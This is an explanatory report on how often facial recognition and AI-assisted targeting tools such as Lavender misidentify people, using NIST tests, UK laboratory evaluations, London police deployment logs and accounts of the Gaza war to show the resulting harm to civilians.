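# Error rates of facial recognition and sensor-based targeting in crowded cities, and the harm to civilians

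## What these systems do and how their errors are measured

Armed forces use software to help decide whom to detain and what to strike. It analyses camera images, drone and satellite footage, and phone network records. Most of this software is described as decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use that term for tools that filter information, make forecasts or recommend actions, such as a target to attack, but leave the decision to a person. In a crowded city, errors in the software can lead forces to detain or bomb civilians. Evidence on how often such errors occur comes from laboratory tests, police deployments and accounts of wars. These sources differ considerably in what they count and how far outsiders can check them.

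### Three recognition tasks

On 19 November 2023, the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha walked through an Israeli military checkpoint on Gaza's central highway, carrying his three-year-old son. Soldiers asked him to step out of the crowd, and within half an hour they called him by his full name, though he had shown no papers. According to three Israeli intelligence officials cited in The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), cameras had scanned his face, software had matched it to his identity, and a program had then found him on a list of wanted persons. Abu Toha said he was beaten and interrogated for two days before soldiers released him and told him it had been a mistake.

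If a drone was also filming the road that day, and the phone in his pocket was reporting its position to the network, software could have been used to answer three separate questions about him.

Face recognition identifies people by comparing a picture of a face with a watchlist, which is a set of stored faces. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) describe in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, part of a test series by the US standards agency NIST, the software finds the face in the picture, turns it into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers stored for everyone on the list, and returns the closest candidates, each with a similarity score. At a checkpoint, the correct output for most passers-by is an empty list. A match provides only an identity. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin of Leiden University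 stresses that such a system cannot assess whether the person is a civilian.

Object detection takes a frame of drone video or a satellite image and draws boxes around parts of it, each with a label ("person", "truck", "rifle") and a confidence score. It doesn't identify individuals, so even a faultless detector could report a man on a road with a child in his arms but not who he was.

Some systems use data about behaviour and contacts to estimate whether a person is a fighter. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli tool called Lavender that gives residents of Gaza a numerical score for the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. Signs that might raise a score include sharing a chat group with a known suspect or changing phones repeatedly. A related tool, the Gospel, produces lists of buildings. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) dispute this account, describing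 Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to look into.

Phone data adds the location of a handset, but someone other than the target may be carrying it, because people in a war zone swap handsets and numbers. Human Rights Watch considers phone location alone too inaccurate to place a particular person at a particular spot for a strike.

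Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes between classifying a person (is he a member of the armed group?) and identifying him (is this man X?). A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform only has to classify him, while a team sent after a named commander only has to identify him. Both are needed when software picks suspects from a whole population's records, because someone must later find the person it picked.

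The face recognition software identified Abu Toha correctly, so a test of it would have counted his arrest as a success. The problem was his inclusion on the list. The officials told The New York Times that someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, and that his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the connection. The army said at the time that there was intelligence about contacts between several civilians and terror organizations.

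### Civilians and fighters

The law of armed conflict defines civilians by exclusion. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the International Committee of the Red Cross's non-binding reading of that law. In a war between a state and an armed group, anyone who belongs to neither the state's forces nor the group is a civilian. The group consists only of fighters, people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities, and an enemy may attack them for as long as they keep that function. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities through a specific act. The act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people or objects, must cause that harm directly, and must support one side against the other. In case of doubt, the person counts as protected. On this reading, a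 clerk in a ministry run by the armed group's political wing is a civilian, whatever his sympathies.

A function of this kind is hard to see from outside, especially in a dense city, where civilians and fighters wear the same clothes, walk the same streets, live in the same buildings, and pass phones to one another.

### From sensor to strike

Armies describe the road to a strike in various ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases (setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission, assessing the result) and note that in practice these overlap and run backwards as well as forwards. For tracing errors a finer division is more useful:

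1. Collect. Cameras, aircraft, phone networks and informants supply raw data, which may be old or false. In files that the Israeli military had apparently put online by accident, Human Rights Watch found population figures for Gaza that fitted a ten-year-old census.
2. Detect. Software or an analyst picks a face, a vehicle or a pattern of calls out of the data, and can miss what is there or mark what is not.
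3. Identify. Someone or something attaches a name to the face, or a class to the person or building. During the Kosovo war NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As Wolf notes, nobody had judged the embassy a lawful target; the attackers took it for a different building.
4. Nominate. An officer puts the person or building on a target list. If the category is too wide, civilians enter the list even when every earlier step went right.
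5. Approve. A commander weighs the target against a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilians whom the strike is likely to kill or injure. The forecast may be too low, or the commander may accept the software's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.
6. Attack. A crew or a weapon has to find the target again. By then the man may have left the house, or his brother may have the phone.
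7. Assess. Analysts judge what the strike did. If they count a dead civilian as a fighter, the mistake drops out of the record and nobody corrects the data behind it.

A false identification by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, whereas an autonomous weapon can go straight from identification to attack. How much protection human review provides is in dispute. The IDF says that an analyst examines each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. But +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that draws on six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that in the first weeks of the Gaza war one officer spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, enough to confirm that the target was a man.

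### Counting the errors

A false positive occurs when a system reports a match or a target where there is none. A false negative occurs when it misses a person or object it was meant to find. In a hypothetical example, a system flags some of 1,000 people in a district, 100 of whom are fighters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilians | 90 | 810 | 900 |
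| Everyone | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The system has produced 90 false positives and 10 false negatives. The base rate, the share of true targets in the population, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are true targets, is 90 in 180, or 50%. It depends on both the software and the base rate, and it falls as fighters become rarer.

For face searches the two rows become people on the watchlist and people who are not on it, and Grother and colleagues define two rates. The false positive identification rate is

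searches for people not on the watchlist that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not on the watchlist.

The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people on the watchlist that return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. The miss rate is one minus this rate.

The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. Lowering it finds more true targets but also more false ones, and raising it does the reverse. No setting is right for every use, and the choice often depends on how many cases staff can review. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and can review ten cases an hour. It might set the threshold so that 2.4% of searches raise a false alarm, which produces 240 cases a day, as many as it can review working around the clock.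 Criminal investigators often set no threshold at all. The software then returns a list of lookalikes for every face, even when the person is not in the database, so the false positive identification rate is 100% and a human reviewer has to decide whether anyone on the list is a match. A soldier who treated the top name on such a list as a match would be misusing it.

False negatives can endanger civilians when a system is used to detect civilians rather than fighters, because the people it misses may be in the line of attack. The Israeli military tracked phones to estimate how far the districts of northern Gaza had emptied before its ground offensive, and Human Rights Watch warned that power cuts and damaged networks would make the data even less accurate. A family whose phone is dead becomes a false negative, and a commander may believe that their street is empty. Failing to detect civilians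 differs from misidentification, in which the attacker mistakes a civilian or a civilian object for a military target.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

The system in the table is 90% accurate by three measures. It flags 90% of the fighters, leaves 90% of the civilians unflagged, and classifies 900 of 1,000 people correctly. The last measure is almost useless when targets are few, since a system that never flagged anybody would also be right about 900 people. Yet half of the people the system flags are civilians.

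At a higher threshold, the system might flag only 20 people, 18 of them fighters. Its precision would be 90%, so it could also be called "90% accurate", though it would miss 82 of the 100 fighters.

Many academic tests of face recognition search only for people who are in the database, and count how often the correct person is the top result. These tests do not measure how often the system wrongly matches people who are not in the database, and at a checkpoint that may be nearly everyone. False alarm rates also depend on whether they are counted per search or per comparison. Grother and colleagues give an example in which one search in 400 raises a false alarm. Because each search runs against 26.1 million stored photos, this equals about one false match in ten billion comparisons, and a seller could correctly quote either figure. Grother and colleagues also prefer to report misses rather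 than hits, because readers stop noticing differences close to 100%. A fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial, but it doubles the number of people missed.

The best-known figure from a war comes from the Israeli army's check of Lavender. According to +972 Magazine, the army approved wide use of the system after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. With 300 cases, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. A more serious limitation is that the sample included only people already flagged, so it measures precision. It does not show how many fighters the system missed or what share of Gaza's civilians it wrongly marked.

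A larger problem is that the 10 percent error rate applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that the total number of people marked, 37,000 at its peak, changed with the threshold. If the threshold was lower at the peak than when the sample was drawn, the number of civilians wrongly marked was probably higher than 3,700, which is 10 percent of 37,000. The army denied to the magazine that such a kill list existed.

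The checkers counted a result as correct if the person had an "affiliation with Hamas", which is wider than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". The check could therefore count a civil defence worker as a correct result even though that person was legally a civilian. If so, more than 10% of the people flagged were civilians even at the original threshold, but nobody outside the army can work out how many more.

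## How face recognition works and why its errors rise with poor images

Nobody outside the Israeli army can repeat its check of Lavender. Face recognition is easier to judge, because NIST tests commercial products on photographs their makers have never seen and publishes how often each one fails. The best products now fail very rarely on posed, well-lit photographs, but much more often on footage from street cameras and drones. An army watching a city has to rely largely on such footage.

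### From a picture to a match

The software first has to find the face. A street scene may contain no faces or dozens, some large and some tiny. This is partly why NIST's 2017 report *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* rates video of people who aren't posing as much harder than portraits. If the software misses a face, it can neither recognise that person nor mistake them for somebody else.

Test results can omit failures at this step. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested a commercial system used in forensic practice. With the default minimum face size, the system failed on 22% of the images, mostly small faces in CCTV stills and video. Lowering the minimum reduced the failure rate to 3.3%. A tester who kept the default and scored only the remaining images would have excluded the hardest fifth of the material, perhaps without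 noticing.

Next the software rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and crops the image to a small square. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) describes four systems that use a square 112 pixels wide. A neural network turns the square into a vector, which in these systems is a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on labelled photographs, without specifying what each number should represent, until two pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

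To compare faces *a* and *b*, these systems measure the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. A score above the threshold counts as a match. Companies use their own scales, so one product may have a threshold of 0.8 and another of 3,500, and a threshold that works for one can't be used for the other.

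Once the software has found a face, the network produces its 512 numbers however poor the picture is. A blurred picture of a wanted man may give a vector far from his stored one, so the software misses him. Or the vector may reflect the blur and shadows more than the face, and be close to a stranger's. Bhatta and colleagues suspect that false top matches often come from chance likenesses of this sort, such as a similar expression, beard or lighting. They also note that once air turbulence distorts a picture badly enough, the networks start to encode the distortions as features of the face.

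### One comparison or thousands

A passport gate makes a one-to-one check. It compares the traveller with the photo in the passport, so there is one chance of a false match. The false match rate, *f*, is the probability that images of two different people score above the match threshold.

A watchlist search compares one face with everybody on the list. If each comparison with a stranger avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*, and the comparisons are independent, then all *N* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The false positive identification rate is therefore about

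1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million per comparison and the watchlist has 37,000 faces, the number of people Lavender had marked at its peak, the formula gives 1 − 0.999999^37,000, or about 3.6%. One in 28 people who are not on the list would set off a false match. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the army would need an *f* of about one in 37 million.

The formula wrongly assumes that *f* is the same for everyone. NIST (2022) gives a version for mixed populations, with a separate false match rate for each pairing of age, sex and country of birth. These differences in rate matter a great deal in a city where the passers-by and the people on the list have similar origins. Geradts mentions an earlier NIST study in which false match rates differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. If the true *f* for a local population were ten times the advertised one in a million, the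 same 37,000-face list would produce false matches for 31% of people not on it, and if *f* were a hundred times the advertised rate, it would do so for 98%.

The assumption that comparisons are independent is doubtful too, because all the comparisons in a search use the same picture, and a bad picture may resemble many stored faces at once. False matches then cluster in a few searches, so for a given average *f*, fewer people set off an alarm than the formula predicts. Some products may also adjust their scores to the contents of the list. NIST points to one algorithm whose false positives grow in line with the size of the list and another whose false positives don't. The formula is therefore good for a first estimate, but a buyer needs a test with a list of the intended size and people like those the system will be used on.

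The software's owner chooses how it handles a high score. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, distinguishes "lights out" operation, in which the system automatically treats the top result as correct, from "investigation", in which it returns candidates for a person to review.

Investigators who search without a threshold get a top candidate every time. Bhatta and colleagues propose a way to check that candidate when the database holds several photos of each person. The candidate's other photos should also rank near the top if the match is correct, but far down the list if the likeness is due to chance. In one test with mugshots, where half of the searches were for people in the database, the match was correct about 85% of the time when a second photo of the top candidate ranked second. An army with only one picture of each suspect could not use the method.

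### Mugshots and other still photos

NIST sorts its large database tests by the kind of picture. Its 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* covered frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photos and unposed "wild" images. NIST (2021) added photos from airport immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travellers, and searched both against portraits close to the passport standard.

The leading products differ by category. In February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*, software from QazSmartVision had the lowest miss rate in several categories, while a newcomer, STCon, ranked third for kiosk photos. By August, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) had announced that it ranked first in most scenarios, including all the mugshot searches, the largest of which involved 12 million people.

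A first-place ranking doesn't show how many people a product misses, but for mugshots the number is very small. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% among 12 million people, or about one search in 1,400.

Turning the head makes the task much harder. ROC (2024), another supplier, reported that several algorithms were about 95% accurate when matching profile views to frontal photos in a database of 1.6 million. That failure rate of one in 20 is some 70 times NEC's, even though the database is smaller, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different products and perhaps different measures. ROC points out that police photographers took both kinds of picture with the subject's cooperation. Border, kiosk and webcam photos are taken under less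 controlled conditions than mugshots, so they probably produce more errors than frontal mugshots.

### Video, distance and height

In 2024 NIST repeated a video test it first ran in 2015. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists the new difficulties: outdoor light, distances of 300 metres or more, steep downward camera angles, and several people in the scene. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) presented the results for 31 algorithms from 11 developers in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* and compared the lowest miss rates from the two years for each of the older scenes.

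| Scene | People on the list | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

Face recognition has improved so much that error rates from ten years ago are a poor guide to what the best software can do now. The concourse result allows ten false positives in 48 hours of footage, which most security services would accept. But these are the best results of any entrant, and Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm makes a large difference. Television footage remained difficult even for the best algorithm, because people turn their heads far from the camera and the stored pictures are unposed as well. An army that fills its watchlist from video or social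 media has the same problem, since neither its footage nor its stored pictures are posed.

At long distances, moving air also distorts the image. Warm and cool air bend light differently, so a face seen through a long lens ripples and blurs. Hom and colleagues report that recognition is possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but that accuracy falls significantly from 650 metres. Their test used a list of 48,000 people and a threshold that gave 1% false alarms. The subjects were cooperative, unlike most people under surveillance in a street.

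The BRIAR programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through atmospheric turbulence, or from towers and drones with cameras angled down by more than 20 degrees, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Even human observers find it very hard to recognise people in aerial footage.

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) gives results for one BRIAR system on 7,642 video clips of 367 people, all with the face in view. At a threshold where 1% of searches for people who were not enrolled raised a false alarm, the face matcher missed 52.4% of the enrolled people. Software to correct for turbulence reduced this to 49.9% at best. The right person was among the top 20 candidates in 87% of searches, so the system often listed the right person but failed to identify them.

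The list in that test had only 184 enrolled people and 490 distractors. By the formula above, a 1% false alarm rate with 674 faces implies an *f* of about one in 67,000. At the same threshold, a list of 37,000 would produce false alarms for about 42% of the people not on it. This is a crude extrapolation, but it shows that a good result with a few hundred faces is weak evidence of how a system will perform with a large watchlist. The operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss more than half of the people on the list.

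For these reasons, researchers increasingly combine the face with body shape and gait. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) covers five such systems on video shot from up to 500 metres away and at angles of up to 30 degrees. Some of the clips never show the full face.

### CCTV stills and single frames

Most city cameras film people from less than 300 metres away, but they are much cheaper than the ones in these tests. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, studied how cheap cameras affect face matching. Few collections of real CCTV images come with known identities, so he generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. He placed each person in everyday scenes and then degraded the images. In his CCTV stills, the face is about 64 or 32 pixels wide, with blur, noise and heavy compression. He also simulated short clips from six types of camera,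 including ceiling, backlit and body-worn cameras.

At a threshold of one false match in 1,000 comparisons, the commercial system missed 13.2% of genuine pairs in the sharp everyday scenes, 17.1% in the CCTV stills and 44.0% in the video. That threshold is lenient for a watchlist, since each search against 37,000 faces would return about 37 false matches. Any threshold strict enough for a checkpoint would cause more misses.

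Geradts found a 44% miss rate on video, while NIST's best entrant missed 5% in a concourse. Part of the difference is probably that NIST's software could follow a person through a whole clip and choose the best moments, whereas Geradts used frames taken from the clips. A man filmed by a crowd camera for ten seconds is more likely to face the lens at some point in that time than in the single screenshot an analyst might search with.

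Synthetic faces also distort the percentages in both directions. The generator made people too alike, which raises false matches and so requires a higher threshold. But the synthetic people hardly age or change their expression, which makes them easier to recognise. The ranking of the three conditions is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. On real pictures of 130 people, taken by surveillance cameras close enough (1 to 4.2 metres) to capture ample facial detail, Geradts got misleading evidence in only 0.5% of pairs.

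### Light, dust, covered faces, ageing and injury

In low light, a camera has to expose for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the signal, which adds grain. Geradts's scenes include night streets, but his overall miss rates combine night and daytime scenes. None of these tests measured the effects of dust or smoke, which are common in a city under bombardment. Both lower the contrast, so their effect is probably similar to that of haze, but any estimate of how many extra errors they cause would be a guess.

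A scarf or mask hides part of the face, and a better camera cannot recover it. In its 2019 report, NIST attributed the errors that remained with good mugshots largely to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor image quality. Ageing matters enough that NIST runs separate tests with photos taken ten or twelve years apart. War makes all these problems worse, because the stored picture may come from an old identity card, and the man at the checkpoint may have lost weight, grown a beard or bandaged one eye.

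### Who gets the false matches

Grother (2024) notes that some algorithms produce many more false matches for women and for people from some countries of origin. Differences between groups also depend on image quality. In Geradts's tests, false match rates hardly differed between groups on passport photos. On CCTV and video, the software wrongly matched Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces two to three times as often as the average face, and European faces hardly ever. All eight systems showed this pattern, and the newest was no fairer than the rest.

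He also tested the commercial system on about 65,000 photos of real faces. Middle Eastern faces had the median false match rate of the seven groups, roughly three times the rate for white faces. Indian faces had the highest rate, at 2.5 times the median.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the UK government published in December 2025, shows how much such differences depend on the threshold. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database after a crime. It reused pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The pictures were mugshots, phone photos, camera snapshots and selfies, all sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The database held about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

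Without a threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then repeated these searches with thresholds and added 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database.

| Threshold | False positive identification rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 8.1% |

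At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate averaged 2.7% but varied widely between groups. It was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At a threshold of 0.70, it was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for white men.

At 0.90 the software made no false matches in any group, but it missed some groups more often than others, finding 98% of the Asian subjects, 91% of the white subjects and 87% of the Black subjects. The lack of false matches is weaker evidence than 3,914 searches would suggest, because those searches involved only 401 people. If false matches depend mainly on the person rather than the photo, a system that wrongly matches one person in 200 would still have about a one in seven chance of completing such a test without a false match.

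The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police forces had lobbied for a lower setting after complaining that a higher one gave them fewer leads. In the table, lowering the setting from 0.90 to 0.80 cuts the misses from 8% to 1%, but nearly all of the added false matches affect people who are not white. The laboratory chose 0.80 for its comparison because the differences show up clearly there, so its percentages don't measure how often real police searches went wrong.

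When police search a database after a crime, the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match harms someone whose photo is in the database, whereas at a checkpoint it harms the person in front of the camera. The mix of people police search for can affect who is falsely matched more than the software's bias does. With equal numbers from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match British arrests, their share fell to 9%.

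Two of the volunteers were identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but it scored photos of the two as high as two photos of the same person. If only one twin had been on a watchlist, the other would probably have set off an alarm. The laboratory left comparisons between the twins out of its false positive rates.

Idemia's algorithm, which replaced Cognitec's software, did much better on the same photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. The algorithm found everyone who was in the database and gave no false matches, so its accuracy did not differ between groups. Differences appeared only when the laboratory moved the threshold far outside that range. At 2,010, where 5% of searches for people not in the database gave a false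 match, the only significant differences were by age, and people in their twenties had the highest rate, 8.2%. At 7,727, where the algorithm found 95% of people overall, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

Better software can remove most of the problem on good photographs, but it may not do so on CCTV. Geradts's groups also had similar results on passport photos and diverged only when the pictures got worse. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that users may have to reset the threshold for their own pictures. A force that used the test's setting of 3,500 on a drone camera would not know its error rate.

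## Live face recognition in crowds, in policing and in war

London's police have used live face recognition in the street for years, which makes it possible to count how often the system fails on real cameras. They park a van with cameras on its roof in a busy street, and when the system matches a passing face to one on a watchlist, officers nearby get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, about one for every 300,000 faces.

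Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. No false alert led to an arrest. In a 2026 statement, the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts for the previous year. The count probably differs because it covers the calendar year.

In February 2024, before the period these figures cover, the cameras matched Shaun Thompson to somebody else. According to the South East Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to court over its use of the technology, and the force won in 2026.

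### The London figures

The force's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), also lists the settings and results of each deployment. The threshold is always 0.64, and the watchlists hold between about 15,000 and 19,000 faces. The entries up to 7 September total roughly 4.1 million faces and 2,400 alerts, 13 of them false. That is again about one false alert per 300,000 faces, with a precision of about 99.5%. Results were similar in very dense crowds. At four sites around Notting Hill on the weekend of the 2026 carnival, the cameras scanned some 293,000 faces and produced 221 alerts, one of them false.

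Researchers from the University of Essex attended six of the early trials. The trade press article *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The force had commissioned the study but criticised its findings. The South East Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

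Better software accounts for part of the change. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a National Physical Laboratory report, gives results for earlier versions of the force's software, NEC's NeoFace. With watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 faces, those versions raised a false alert for about 0.1% of people not on the list. The rate has since fallen about 300-fold, even though the lists are several times longer. The force has also set its threshold above the software's default of 0.60. A longer list also probably includes more of the people walking past, which raises precision even if the software stays the same.

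London's false alert rate is also far below the 0.1% maximum that the College of Policing suggests for most scenarios in its national guidance. A force that scanned three million faces could meet that guideline with 3,000 false alerts, or three for every arrest the London police made.

BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the 2024–25 period were Black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, while the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18; if a third were, about one time in 300. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also cause such an imbalance, because false matches tend to be between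 people who look alike, and ten cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### What the records leave out

Nobody can count the wanted people who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, so the log can be used to calculate a false positive rate but not a miss rate. A system that recognised only one wanted person in ten could have an equally low false positive rate.

The number of false alerts also depends on how the force classifies them. Its log divides alerts into confirmed and unconfirmed, and each of those into true and false. An alert presumably stays unconfirmed when the person walks on before officers can check. Nearly 40 of the 2,400 alerts are unconfirmed, and the force recorded all of them as true. If they were all false, the number of false alerts would rise from 13 to about 50, or one in 80,000 faces, and precision would fall to 98%. That would still be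 a good result, but the false alert rate would be about four times the official one. A few entries are also inconsistent. For example, three alerts at King's Cross on 16 May appear in none of the four categories.

A true alert means only that the software recognised somebody on the list. In Croydon on 28 February, 21 of the 23 alerts were confirmed as true, but officers made seven arrests and took no action in 12 cases. Some people are on the list because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. The log cannot show whether the people identified belonged on the list.

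Outsiders also cannot check some of the results. The force reported a single false alert among almost half a million faces in a Croydon pilot with cameras on lampposts, but it has not released the full evaluation, according to Statewatch. The figure is in line with the rest of the London record, though.

### Sending volunteers past the cameras

Testers can measure misses only if they know who is in the crowd, so in July and August 2022 the National Physical Laboratory sent 401 volunteers past police cameras on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in the centre of Cardiff. Most of them walked past about ten times, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public, and staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to log every walk. The laboratory later used photos of the same volunteers to test Cognitec's software.

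The laboratory saved the video and later ran it against about 180,000 police custody photos. To measure misses, it added the volunteers' portraits to those photos and counted each failure to recognise a volunteer. To measure false positives, it left the portraits out, so that any match was wrong. Each measurement covered about 4,000 walks.

Mansfield used the video to test NeoFace V4, the version the London police were using. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same method and video to test software from the Israeli company Corsight.

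| Software | Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| NEC NeoFace V4 | 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% |
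| Corsight Apollo 4 | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% |

The false positive rates apply to a watchlist about ten times as long as London's. The laboratory assumes that the rates fall in proportion to the list's length, as the formula for watchlist searches implies when rates are low. At a threshold of 55, it expects Corsight's software to raise one false alert for every 5,700 people not on the list when the list has 18,000 faces, and one for every 57,000 when it has 1,800.

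The zeros in the table are weak evidence. A system that makes no false matches in 4,000 independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 0.075%, which for a list of London's size would mean one false alert per roughly 13,000 people. The police log covers millions of faces, so it is a much larger sample for false alerts, but the only evidence on misses comes from the volunteers.

At London's setting of 0.64, NeoFace recognised the volunteers on 79% of their walks. If wanted people are equally easy to recognise, the system missed someone on the list about 640 times, in addition to the roughly 2,400 true alerts in the 2026 log. The real number of misses is probably higher. The laboratory had told its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, the days were bright and sunny, and the watchlist portraits were taken on the same day as the walks. Someone the courts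 have wanted for ten years may look quite different from their photo and may avoid facing the camera.

### Who the software misses and who it flags

The averages don't show how widely false alerts vary between people and between days. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software produced seven false alerts involving only three volunteers. The averages for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks past the cameras. In his tests with still photos, Mansfield also found one volunteer who resembled five different strangers on the list, and he could not explain why. Such people are a small minority, but a false positive rate averages their errors over everyone. Someone who resembles a face on the list and lives beside a permanent checkpoint could set off an alarm on many of the days they pass it.

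False positives also rose unevenly as the threshold fell. At a threshold of 50, Corsight's software wrongly matched Black women on 2.67% of their walks and never wrongly matched a white volunteer. With a list of 18,000 faces, the rate for Black women would fall to about one in 375, still well above the guideline of one in 1,000, so the National Physical Laboratory considers the software inequitable at that setting. At 55 it considers the software equitable because the remaining differences are not statistically significant, although seven false alerts are too few to rule out a difference.

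Crowding mainly increases misses. Mansfield found that NeoFace recognised 85% of the volunteers when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 91% when fewer were. On the busiest day, it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter volunteers, probably because other people stood between them and the camera. A system meant to find missing children or hostages in a packed street would have the same trouble.

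In Cardiff, extreme heat knocked out the cameras, and the team put up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in the new video were smaller and less frontal, so recognition fell significantly. Accuracy recovered when the laboratory relaxed the software's limits on the size and angle of a face. Similar changes at the London sites raised the true positive rate at a threshold of 0.60 from 85% to 89%, but they also let in poorer pictures, which were more likely to match the wrong person. Soldiers who set up a roadside camera in a hurry would face the same trade-off, and without test volunteers they could not measure the result.

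### A second test of Corsight's software

Essex Police use Corsight's software. University of Cambridge researchers tested it by hiring 188 actors to walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in live use, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at a threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's figure for the true positive rate at that threshold was 89%.

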